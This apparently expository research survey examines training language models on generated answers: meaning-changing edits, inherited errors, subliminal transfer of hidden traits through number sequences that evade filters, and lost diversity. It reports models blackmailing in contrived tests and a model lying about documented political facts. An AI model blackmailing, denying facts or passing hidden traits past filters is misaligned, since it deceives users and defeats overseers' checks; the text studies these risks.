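Telling a model to change very little does not reliably protect a text's meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and asked for anything from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections only.

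In one example, a student argues that America may not be ready for self-driving cars because their benefits do not outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku was told to correct only the grammar, but it reversed the reason, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, which no longer follows, and added that the country should wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently. A model trained on this text would learn an argument that the student did not make.

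The models' edits changed the essays' vector representations more than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns, which made the essays less personal. The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%.

These figures do not show how often an edit changed the author's meaning, because the vectors respond to wording as well as content and some of the expert comments asked for changes to the argument. The sample is also small and covers a single topic. For training data, the loss of a personal voice may even be intentional, as it was in LIMA, but reversing an argument is a more serious change that a measure of style would not detect.

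Human raters in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also saw edits that replaced an author's statement with unrelated content. The edits they rated most humanlike were small, such as changing "not mix" to "remain separate".

Human demonstrations may already be partly machine-written. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid online workers for written responses, and 44 had noticed responses that came from a language model. Six of the 44 had kept such responses without labeling them or treating them differently. The true number who received them could be higher than 44, since the researchers relied mainly on writing style and unusually fast work to spot them. A developer who buys demonstrations to preserve human knowledge may therefore be rewriting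 another model's answer.

### What the checks can miss

Each case used a different check, usually aimed at one kind of error.

| Check | Where it was used | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the match between page and instruction | Web pages, before rewriting | Facts that the rewriter adds or drops |
| Search for evidence behind each claim | Customer support | Missing information that the customer needs |
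| Questions about each claim | Open Assistant answers | Mistakes shared by the human author and the target model |
| Search for memory-related words, copied phrases and numbers | Robotics | Paraphrased notes, and actions chosen because of them |
| Judge model that looks for hallucinations | Customer support, GPT-5.5 records | Errors that the judge does not recognize, and answers that are true but unhelpful |

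The support team tested its hallucination judge on 1,025 answers that people had also reviewed. The judge flagged 74% of the answers that at least one reviewer had flagged, and reviewers had flagged 83% of the answers that the judge flagged. In some disagreements the reviewers were wrong, because their software had corrupted currency symbols or they had overlooked missing information. But the team also confirmed 103 substantive errors that the judge had missed.

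Filtering can change a model's behavior even when the judge is right. The support team's filter removed flagged text answers but kept records in which the agent had transferred the customer. After training on the filtered set, the model answered in text less often (60.2% of cases, down from 70.5%) and left the referral service for general support more often (22.9%, up from 15.2%). In rewriting, falling back to the original answers would keep the prompts for the flagged answers in the training set, but also restore the unsupported claims that the rewriter was meant to remove.

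A checker can catch invented content, such as the quotations in the Shazam press release, by looking for support for each rewritten claim in the human original or other approved evidence. It can catch missing content, such as the cost figures in the San Jose answer, by looking in the rewritten response for every important, supportable claim from the original. It also has to compare how the claims relate to one another. The edited essay on self-driving cars still mentioned benefits, drawbacks and a country that wasn't ready, so a check of individual claims could miss the change in how they were connected.

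## Traits a trained model takes over from the generator

Comparing each rewritten response with its human original can catch a generator's individual mistakes. Mistakes and habits that recur throughout the generator's writing are harder to deal with, because the training set repeats them and contains few counterexamples.

### Scattered and shared errors

Take 1,000 prompts with ten answers each. In one training set, ten authors answer every prompt, and each errs independently on 10% of the prompts. In another, a single generator writes all the answers and has a fixed misconception about 100 of the prompts. Each set contains about 1,000 wrong answers. Among the authors, the chance that at least six of the ten answers to a prompt are wrong is

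Σ C(10, j) · 0.1^j · 0.9^(10−j) ≈ 0.00015

where j runs from 6 to 10. A wrong majority should therefore occur on about one prompt in 6,800. With the generator it occurs on one in ten, and all ten answers to those prompts are wrong.

A model that perfectly fitted either the human demonstrations or the generated ones would be wrong 10% of the time at temperature 1. Under greedy decoding, the model trained on human demonstrations would almost always be right, provided the correct answers agree. The model trained on generated text would repeat the generator's 100 mistakes.

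Most SFT sets have only one answer per prompt, but answers to related prompts can still contradict one person's mistake. If ten people each answer a different question about the same tax deadline and one gets the date wrong, that answer conflicts with the other nine. A generator that has learned the wrong date repeats it in all ten answers.

The example overstates the difference between people and the generator. People share misconceptions too, and the generator's random errors vary from sample to sample, so they can cancel out just as people's do.

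### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, several open models trained on ChatGPT's answers seemed nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training GPT-2 and LLaMA models on ChatGPT answers that others had collected or posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

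LLaMA learned ChatGPT's style when trained on its answers. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time before training and 81% after training on 150 million tokens. When ChatGPT answered the same prompts a second time, it gave a list again 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers to have an authoritative tone before training and 98% after.

Factual accuracy, however, fell. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA dropped from 20% to 15% and the 7-billion-parameter one from 17% to 10%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. In one example, the best imitator explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong. Part of the drop may come from exact-match scoring, which penalized conversational answers. Gudibande and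 colleagues suspect a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

Facts did carry over when the training data focused on them. After training on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT, the larger LLaMA scored 27%. The problem with models trained to imitate ChatGPT broadly was therefore more that they copied its confidence without its knowledge than that they copied its errors.

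Models trained on more of ChatGPT's answers produced less toxic text because they learned to decline questionable requests as ChatGPT did. Gudibande and colleagues count this as a benefit, since it saves the cost of collecting safety data. However, a developer who regenerates answers with another company's model also adopts that company's refusal policy, including any needless refusals.

### Changes that overshoot the generator

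In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) measured a wider range of traits. They had Llama-2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B each answer the 52,000 Alpaca prompts, then trained each model on its own answers and on the other's. The toxicity score is based on the most toxic of 25 continuations of a provocative prompt. The last column is the sum of the bias scores for six categories, such as age and religion, on a question-answering test where zero means no bias.

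| Target model | Generator | Mean length in tokens | Toxicity | Summed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 197 | 71.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Itself | 191 | 64.4 | 41.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Mixtral | 330 | 77.2 | 35.5 |
| Mixtral | None | 148 | 65.2 | 68.3 |
| Mixtral | Itself | 134 | 71.1 | 76.2 |
| Mixtral | Llama-2-7B | 346 | 86.5 | 43.6 |

Training on another model's answers sometimes moved a trait away from the generator's level, or past it. Mixtral's bias fell almost to Llama's level after it trained on Llama's answers, but Llama's bias also fell after it trained on answers from the more biased Mixtral. Both cross-trained models became more toxic than either original model and wrote far longer answers than either normally did. The length measurements used different prompts from the training data, so the training answers may have been longer than the original models' averages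 suggest.

Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest that toxicity may have changed because the models lost some of their safety training. If so, some apparent inheritance from the generator is actually damage from training on unfamiliar text. The models' answer lengths are consistent with this explanation, since they changed much less when each model trained on its own answers.

The models' preferences as judges followed the generator more closely. After training on Llama's answers, Mixtral chose answers from Llama-based models 4.4 percentage points more often, and its agreement with human judgments fell by almost ten points. Llama's agreement with human judgments rose by 4.6 points after it trained on Mixtral's answers. A developer who later uses the target model to filter or score data may pass on the generator's preferences again. The paper lists calibration (how well a model's confidence matches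 its accuracy) among its measures, but its tables give no results for it.

### Subliminal learning

A trait can pass to the target model through text that has no apparent connection with it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. (Scientific American noted in April 2026 that the study had since appeared in *Nature*.) Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both generator and target model:

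1. Give the generator a system prompt that makes it love an animal, such as an owl.
2. Ask it to continue sequences of numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on the remaining answers with the ordinary SFT loss, leaving out the system prompt.
5. Ask the fine-tuned model for its favorite animal, in 50 different wordings.

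The results depend heavily on how training changes the model's weights. LoRA adapters restrict the change in each weight matrix to a few directions, and the number of directions is the adapter's rank. Full fine-tuning has no such restriction.

| Target model | Favorite animal of the generator | Number sequences | Answers naming that animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rank-1 adapter | Cat | 25,800 | 87% |
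| Qwen, full fine-tuning | Cat | 25,800 | 3% |
| Qwen, full fine-tuning | Owl | 1,000,000 | 86% |
| Qwen, various adapters | Cat | 1,000,000 | 57–80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, various adapters | Cat | 1,000,000 | A few percent |

The last two rows use the same sequences, all written by Qwen. Llama named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training, so a little of the preference did transfer to a different model family. The effect was far stronger in the model that shared the generator's starting parameters.

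The numbers can carry the preference because the system prompt slightly changes which numbers the generator writes. Let s be the system prompt and average over answers y sampled with it in place. Then

E[log p(y | x, s) − log p(y | x)] ≥ 0

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers with and without the prompt, and it is zero only if the prompt makes no difference to the numbers. If the divergence were a thousandth of a bit per sequence, nobody could spot the preference in a single answer, but 500,000 sequences would contain 500 bits of evidence for it.

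That explains how the data can contain a signal, but not why the signal makes the target model prefer cats. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the system prompt acts much like a single vector added to the model's internal activations, and that training installs this vector in the target model. An identical copy of the generator can reproduce the altered numbers by making the same internal change, which also changes its favorite animal. In a different network, the change that best reproduces the numbers may have nothing to do with cats. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) supports this account with an experiment in which researchers put such a vector directly into the generator and part of it reappeared in the target model.

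A toy experiment that Feng and colleagues repeated shows the role of shared initial parameters more clearly. One small network learns to recognize handwritten digits. It also has extra outputs with no assigned meaning, and a second network with the same initial parameters then learns to match three of them on images of random noise. The second network learns to classify digits without having seen any.

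### How robust the effect is

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the effect occurs only with adapters of intermediate rank and disappears with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues attribute the first finding to using one learning rate for all ranks. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transmitted the preference most strongly, and full fine-tuning also transmitted it given enough data. Repeating a small set many times was less effective than adding new sequences.

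For each rank, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, which probably exaggerates what would happen in ordinary training. When they instead chose the rate with the lowest loss on unseen sequences, as a developer might, the preference for owls or dogs barely transferred, though the preference for cats still did at low ranks.

The effect can also depend on the system prompt used in training and testing. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model trained on numbers from a generator with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under its default system prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%. They found no transfer with Llama 3.1, even when it was both the generator and the model being trained.

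Most experiments concern simple preferences, and some of these, such as a liking for leopards, still don't transfer reliably. But recent work has extended the effect to more useful and more dangerous traits. In one experiment that Feng and colleagues repeated, a generator was fine-tuned to count letters and then answered ordinary Alpaca instructions. A target model trained on those answers became better at counting letters. In another, the target model was trained on number sequences and learned to answer in French when a question contained a female name. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports transfer through a task involving images and numbers, and the effect was again stronger with more data.

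### Political slant and other traits in ordinary answers

Number sequences are unusual training data. In ordinary answers, a generator's preferences can affect its word choice in ways a filter can easily miss. In a variant called phantom transfer, the generator answers everyday instructions while favoring something such as Catholicism, and a judge model removes every answer that seems to refer to it. Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 of the remaining answers still contained words such as "grace" or "reverence". When they filtered a similar set with a newer judge, models trained on it with rank-1 adapters named Catholicism about half as often. Such subtle word choices could also explain why phantom transfer works across model families.

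Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, tested whether a trained model takes over traits that released models already have. For political slant, the generator was Qwen3.5-9B. A judge model classed about 44% of its answers on subjects such as Tiananmen or the Uyghurs as active lies. Qwen answered 20,000 general prompts, and Conmy removed the four that a classifier flagged as sensitive to China. After training on the rest, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 denied about 35% of the documented facts in the test, up from about 1%. The earlier figure is an imperfect baseline because the untrained Llama was a base model, not a chat model. Conmy mentions that answers about politics in general, rather than about China, may have carried the slant.

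Other traits transferred less consistently. Gemma 4 blackmailed someone almost every time in a contrived test with conflicting goals. Nvidia's Nemotron resorted to blackmail in about 5% of runs before training on Gemma's answers and 26% afterwards. A Qwen base model trained on the same answers almost never did. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts, which seemed the most likely source, left Nemotron's rate at 26%.

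Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing training answers that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. It examines three traits that Gemini had after SFT: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in tests.

### Self-rewriting or a generator from another family

Subliminal learning is strongest when the generator and the target model have the same parameters, as they do in self-rewriting. The generator can only pass on a new trait if it has one that the target lacks. Its instructions can give it such a trait, and the target usually doesn't see those instructions during training. For example, a system prompt might tell the generator to love cats and then be removed before fine-tuning. Meta's safety context distillation removes its safety prompt in the same way.

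Meta wanted the effects of its instructions to carry over, but unintended effects could carry over in the same way. For example, a rewriting template that makes a model slightly more deferential might make the target model more deferential on subjects the training set doesn't cover. The original SDFT experiments measured safety, helpfulness and task accuracy, which could easily miss this kind of change. The same risk arises when a developer generates answers with an older or separately fine-tuned version of the target model, as Reflection did for Beam.

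Using a generator from another model family largely prevents this hidden transfer, judging by how weakly traits passed from Qwen to Llama through numbers. It does not prevent the transfer of traits that the wording itself conveys. Political slant passed from Qwen to Llama in Conmy's experiments, and a tendency to blackmail passed from Gemma to Nemotron, so a developer still has to test the target model for the generator's known traits. Training on the unfamiliar text can also cause more forgetting.

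### The generator's own training data

A generator's output can also contain near-copies of its own training data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Extracting alignment data in open models* with OLMo 2, whose post-training data are public. They gave the model only the markers that come before a user's message, so that it generated both a question and an answer. They then turned each result into a vector and looked for the closest match among the 939,000 examples in OLMo 2's SFT set.

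Many of the extracted texts were close to real training examples. In one, the model reproduced a multiple-choice math problem with the same question and correct answer, 5184, but different wrong options. The two versions scored 0.986 for similarity of meaning but only 0.699 for similarity of spelling, so a conventional test, which requires a spelling score of 0.9, would have missed the match. Barbero and colleagues estimate that such tests miss at least 90% of the data that can be extracted. Training a base model on the extracted text recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

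Some researchers infer that training on another model's output is partly indirect training on that model's data. When the developer supplies the prompts and the model writes only the answers, the rate of near-copies of the generator's training data may be quite different from the rate when the model also invents the questions. Still, a developer who discards its own annotators' answers may unknowingly replace them with versions of answers that another company's annotators wrote, including their mistakes. If the generator's training data included benchmark questions, its answers could also pass these on and inflate the target model's scores.

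### Correcting one generator

Human authors have biases too, and a developer often can't tell which author introduced which bias. A single generator is easier to examine. Estimating its error rate to within two percentage points takes about 860 checked answers if the rate is near 10%, whereas examining 40 writers individually would take that many from each. InstructGPT's contractors wrote only about 320 demonstrations each on average, too few for an estimate that precise.

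Developers can also counter a generator's traits once they have found them. Shimabucoro and colleagues collected several answers to each prompt and trained on the least toxic one. This lowered Mixtral's toxicity score from 65.2 to about 43, while training on randomly chosen answers raised it to between 70 and 73. The same automatic classifier selected the answers and scored the trained model, so some of the improvement may be specific to that classifier.

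Conmy's corrections replaced or added answers instead of deleting them. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from Gemma 3, only about 3% of the training set, cut the share of facts that the Llama model denied from over 30% to about 5%. Adding the same questions with Qwen's own answers raised that share to 48%. Having a different model answer the role-play prompts reduced Nemotron's blackmail rate from 26% to 8.7%.

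These corrections worked because Conmy already knew which trait to look for, had a test for it, and had another model without the trait to write the new answers. Without all three, having a single generator is no advantage, and its bias remains in every answer. Even a successful correction may be narrow, since the 660 questions covered the same subject as the test. Conmy compares such fixes to whack-a-mole.

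Reading a sample of the generator's answers is not enough either, since the answers that transmitted the slant were almost entirely about other things. A developer has to train a model on the answers, preferably with the planned training settings, and test it. The settings matter because the same data can transmit a trait under one setting but not another.

Developers also can no longer count on human authors to make independent mistakes. In research that Velutharambath and colleagues cite, 34% of participants on one crowdsourcing platform said they used language models for open-ended questions. In their own survey, 14 of the 44 researchers who had noticed machine-written responses had seen close similarities between different workers' answers. If many workers use the same model, their answers may share its errors, and the developer won't know which model to test.

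## Diversity lost when one model writes the answers

When crowdworkers paste in text from the same language model, the developer loses the differences their own writing would have had, including their independent mistakes. A developer who has one model answer every prompt deliberately removes all the variation between authors. How much this matters depends on what kind of variety is lost.

### Wording, ideas and viewpoints

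Answers to the same prompt can differ in wording, ideas or viewpoint. A common measure of diversity in wording is distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of such sequences. The answers "use cold water" and "use cold salt water" contain five two-word sequences, four of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.8. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses five-word sequences.

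For ideas, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, have a model write many stories that begin "Once upon a time". A judge model then gives each story a one-word label for its location, its genre, its main character's name and five other features. If qi is the share of stories with label i, the entropy for that feature is

H = −Σ qi log qi

With base-2 logarithms, ten stories set in ten different places have an entropy of 3.32 bits. If nine take place in the same village and one in Baghdad, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The final score is the average over the eight features.

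The formula can also measure diversity of viewpoints if each answer is labelled by the position it takes. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) samples five answers to a controversial question and has GPT-4 label each one "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Three "yes" answers and two "no" answers give an entropy of 0.97 bits, and five answers with the same label give zero.

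Training can make a model's answers more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model. On story prompts, by the end of one line of training, a measure of variety in wording had risen from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between stories had fallen from 0.54 to 0.20. On questions about contested values, distance in meaning fell by 78%, yet the answers still tended to contradict one another. The researchers could not tell whether the model was expressing several viewpoints or was incoherent.

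### People and models answering the same questions

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 crowdworkers on Prolific and Mechanical Turk about drones and privacy. They suspected participants of using a language model if they copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something in for every open question, or admitted using a model. Of the 199 participants who could copy and paste, 46 met at least one of these criteria. The table compares answers to a question about how drone operators should handle personal data.

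| | Suspected machine answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity in meaning within the group | 0.535 | 0.347 |
| Average overlap in words within the group | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| Median number of themes per answer | 4 | 1 |
| Median length in words | 31 | 12 |

The suspected machine answers were individually broader but more similar to one another. The same pattern appeared when participants were asked whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected answers named a scientist or technologist, and six of those named Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants chose anyone in that category. People writing for themselves most often named someone they knew.

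However, this is also largely a comparison between two platforms. By the reported rates, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, compared with only eight of the others. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, and some may have coordinated their answers.

Other comparisons without this problem found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) gave models story prompts from a Reddit writing forum and found that the human stories were consistently less alike than the model-written ones. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also found more variety in human texts. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a study of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

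All of these compare many people with one model at a time. One person who wrote 50 stories would presumably repeat favorite names and plots too. But this many-to-one comparison is the relevant one for training data, because a developer who regenerates its demonstrations replaces many authors with a single model.

### Which stage of training narrows the output

Less varied training answers do not necessarily make a less varied model. Chat models usually go through two more stages after SFT. One is often direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favor the better of two answers. The other is reinforcement learning, often on tasks where a program can check the answer.

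Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Mind the Gap*, measured how these stages affect storytelling. They took 53 prompts, with 50 human stories for each, from a Reddit collection that predates ChatGPT. Five base models and their instruction-tuned versions wrote 50 stories per prompt, each starting from the first 20 tokens of a human story. The main measure was the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct texts a set contains. It ranges from 1, if all 50 stories are identical, to 50, if none resembles another.

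All five instruction-tuned models wrote stories that varied less in wording and meaning than their base versions' stories. OLMo and OLMo 2 have public intermediate versions, so the team could examine each training stage separately. SFT and DPO both reduced variety, DPO more than SFT, and reinforcement learning had little effect. The true loss may be larger, because the 50 human openings added some variety to every set of stories.

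DPO does not always reduce diversity the most. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same three training stages with different data. The Think version's SFT data came from two reasoning models, while the Instruct version's came from more varied sources, including several GPT models. The table shows the change in variety of meaning after each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

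| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Training on text from two generators apparently left little diversity for DPO to remove. But the Instruct version started its SFT from the Think version's SFT model, so the 38-point loss is what remained after retraining a model that had already lost diversity. The two datasets also differed in content, and models wrote much of both.

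Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems.

### The annotation study

Springer and colleagues explain the narrowing as a side effect of what SFT optimizes. Let z stand for the content of a response, such as its topic, characters and setting. The probability of a response y to a prompt x is then

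p(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over possible contents. R is the choice of what to write about, and Q is the way of writing it. Developers usually want SFT to change Q, but ordinary SFT also pulls R toward the narrower range of content in the training responses. The team's method trains only Q:

1. During pretraining, put short tags before each passage that describe its content, such as its topic, location and characters, so that the model learns to predict tags as well as text.
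2. During SFT, put tags describing the response between the prompt and the response, but leave them out of the loss.
3. At use, let the model write its own tags and then a response that fits them. Keep only the response.

The team pretrained models of three sizes from scratch and fine-tuned them on a public instruction dataset. The table gives the average entropy of the models' stories.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | SFT with tags | Share of the loss avoided |
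|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper's headline result, a roughly sixfold reduction in collapse, comes from the largest model, which lost 0.26 with tags and 1.68 without. The other two models benefited less, and the benefit didn't increase steadily with size. The method did not make the models noticeably less capable. The largest scored 36.4% on grade-school math with tags and 35.4% without, and average scores on other benchmarks were also close.

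When the largest model wrote stories without first writing tags, entropy fell to 7.01, barely above ordinary SFT, so the variety comes from the tags. The method also needs tags in pretraining. Adding them only during SFT gave results close to ordinary SFT, so a developer can't apply the method to an existing base model.

In a controlled experiment, the team built SFT sets of about 200,000 short stories each, with 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, the model's range of topics followed the range in its training set. The training set's range had much less effect on the tagged version. This is the most direct evidence that training on a narrow set of answers narrows what a model writes. But the team varied the number of topics in machine-written stories, not the number or kind of authors.

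### Separating the generator's share

None of these experiments includes a model fine-tuned only on human answers, so we can't tell from them how much of the narrowing comes from the generator. Some of it would probably occur no matter who wrote the data, because a base model continues text of every kind, including spam and computer code, and useful answers are less varied than that. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an idea of the size of this effect in *Narrative Flattening*, where they had a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue stories from *The New Yorker*. The base model's writing style varied six times as much from story to story as the human authors' did. That ratio fell to 0.84 after SFT and to about half after DPO.

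Write D for the variety of a model's answers. The total loss from training on generated answers has two parts:

D(base) − D(generated) = [D(base) − D(human)] + [D(human) − D(generated)]

Supervised fine-tuning on human answers narrows a model's outputs, so the generator's effect has to be measured separately. This requires fine-tuning the same model twice on the same prompts, once with human answers and once with generated ones. The generator's effect is the difference in output diversity between the two fine-tuned models.

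Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) come closest to this in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. They took Dolly's 15,000 human-written examples and had models answer the same prompts. One set of answers came from a single Llama 3.1 model, and another from four models by different developers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on each set and had it answer about 1,500 new Dolly prompts. The generators were about the same size as the fine-tuned model. The scores below measure variety of wording, where 100 means no sequence of one to three words repeats.

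| Training answers | 8 billion parameters, within answers | 8 billion, between answers | 70 billion, within answers | 70 billion, between answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.12 | 55.11 | 78.11 | 58.39 |
| Human | 76.55 | 52.08 | 80.56 | 61.46 |
| Four generators | 75.49 | 52.99 | 77.35 | 58.92 |
| One generator | 73.08 | 53.74 | 75.80 | 55.07 |

Models trained on human data varied their wording most within each answer, scoring 3.5 points higher than with data from the single generator for the smaller model and 4.8 points higher for the larger. Length could explain part of this gap, because human training answers averaged 79 tokens and generated ones 243, and longer texts have more room for repetition. Variety between answers was 6.4 points higher with human data than with the single generator for the larger model, but 1.7 points lower for the smaller. These figures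 come from samples of 100 answers, with no reported significance test.

Having a model write the answers therefore seems to account for some of the lost diversity in wording, though not in every comparison. The evidence is weaker for ideas. Answers from the models trained on human data were slightly further apart in meaning (0.968 against 0.957 for the smaller model), but the differences between training sets were not significant. Schaffelder and Gatt did not measure diversity of viewpoints.

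The design has two limitations. The target models had already been instruction-tuned, which may have removed much of the variety. Each fine-tuned model also answered each test prompt only once, so the scores compare answers to different questions, whereas authors vary in how they answer the same question. To measure how much of that variation a model has learned, researchers would have to sample many answers to each prompt from both fine-tuned models, and none of these studies did so.

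### Diversity and test loss

If generated answers are too uniform, making them more varied might solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues tested this on questions about long stories and on five-sentence story completions. For each task, they had a language model create seven training sets of increasing variety. They then fine-tuned three models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters and measured loss on human-written test examples.

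Training on more varied generated sets generally gave a lower loss, but training on human-written sets gave a lower loss still. This was true even for story completion, where some generated sets were more varied than the human one. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the kind of text. The generated stories had a different distribution of lengths from the human ones and were far from them on a measure of distance between distributions. The most varied set was the furthest away, at 3.02, compared with 2.45 for the least varied, so adding variety did not make the generated stories more like the human ones.

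In a further test with different amounts of question-answering data, however, more variety made the smallest model worse and helped the 1-billion-parameter model only up to a point.

LIMA showed that test loss is also a poor guide to the quality of a model's answers. These results show that generated data is a poor substitute for human data for predicting what people write, but not that a chat model trained on generated data gives worse answers.

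### One long answer in place of many short ones

Lake and colleagues argue that much of the apparent loss of diversity is harmless. A base model may give one argument in one sample and a different one in the next, while a chat model may put both in a single answer and repeat that answer every time. The researchers borrow the terms "distributional pluralism" for a range of views across separate answers and "Overton pluralism" for a range of views within a single answer.

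One study compared the base and chat versions of the smallest Llama 2 on 434 controversial questions and 50 open-ended ones from LIMA. On the controversial questions, the average word overlap between samples was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model, whose answers were 11 times longer. GPT-4 then rated how fully a chat answer covered each base answer and how helpful that base answer was. When the chat answer left out most of a base answer's content, the base answer was usually unhelpful.

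The labels for viewpoints showed a similar shift. Most base answers took one side, while most chat answers presented both. The entropy of viewpoints therefore fell, even though the typical answer contained more of them. A developer who looked only at the entropy could wrongly conclude that a view had disappeared, when most chat answers included it.

The survey answers about drones partly fit this account. Suppose there are eight possible themes. If each person mentions one at random, two answers share a theme one time in eight. If a model mentions four at random in each answer, two of its answers share two themes on average. The model's answers are more alike, even though together they still cover all eight themes. But the themes in the real machine answers were not the ones people cared about most. People writing for themselves asked for their data to be deleted nearly three times as often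 as suspected model users did (29.6% against 11.1%), even though the machine answers contained more themes.

The Overton study also has limits. GPT-4 judged helpfulness, so it could have mistaken an unusual but worthwhile idea for a useless one. The chat model had gone through reinforcement learning as well as SFT. The study used a base model for comparison, not a group of human authors, so it can show that training kept the useful part of what the base model would have written, but not that it kept what annotators would have written. Lake and colleagues point out that they tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters and two sets of English questions. They did not examine questions about personal identity, and their analysis cannot detect views missing from the base model.

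### Fiction and contested values

When people ask for a story, a poem, a joke or a name for a cat, each answer gives only one, so variety has to come from differences between answers. A question about the causes of a war is different because one long answer can list five of them.

Individual stories may improve even as they become less varied. In the Olmo 3 experiments, a judge model preferred the fully trained versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Users who want only one story benefit, but the stories they get from the same prompt resemble one another.

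Li and colleagues show that diversity can also fall within a single story. Human authors alternate between staying with a subject and changing it abruptly. The fully trained OLMo model's shifts varied 22% less in size. About 20% of sentences in the human continuations expressed conflict, compared with 7.5% of the model's, and the share of emotionally neutral sentences rose from 29% to 45%. The model also wrote in almost the same style whether it was continuing *New Yorker* fiction or amateur stories from a public website. The researchers did not ask readers whether the stories felt flatter, and they could not identify which training data caused the change.

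On questions of contested values, an answer can present both sides without showing how many people hold each view or arguing for either as its supporters would. A model also cannot always accommodate both views. When demonstration writers disagree about whether to refuse a request, the model can explain the disagreement, but it still has to either help or refuse.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to use several generators. In the experiments with Dolly prompts, this usually kept the wording more varied than using one. It also helped the fine-tuned model predict human-written answers. For the smaller Llama, the average perplexity of human test answers was 8.33 before fine-tuning. It rose to 11.04 after training on one generator's answers, but fell to 6.88 with four generators and to 4.34 with human answers.

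However, the single generator in that test was the target model itself, and training a model on its own unselected answers teaches it little. The four-generator set added three models unfamiliar to the target, so its results could reflect either the unfamiliar text or the larger number of generators. To separate the two effects, Schaffelder and Gatt would have needed sets written entirely by Qwen, Gemma or Falcon. Using more generators also did little to increase the variety of ideas, which fits Feuer and Hegde's observation that different models give unusually similar answers. Mixing generators is an inexpensive way to vary the wording, but there is little evidence that it restores human viewpoints.

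The evidence for keeping some human answers is stronger, at least as measured by test loss. When Zhu and colleagues held the size of the training set constant, replacing even 10% of the human examples with generated ones raised the loss, and replacing more raised it further. Adding generated examples to 2,204 human question-and-answer examples instead lowered the loss at first, though for the 1-billion-parameter model it rose again once generated examples made up around 80% of the set. For story completion, the loss rose as the generated share increased.

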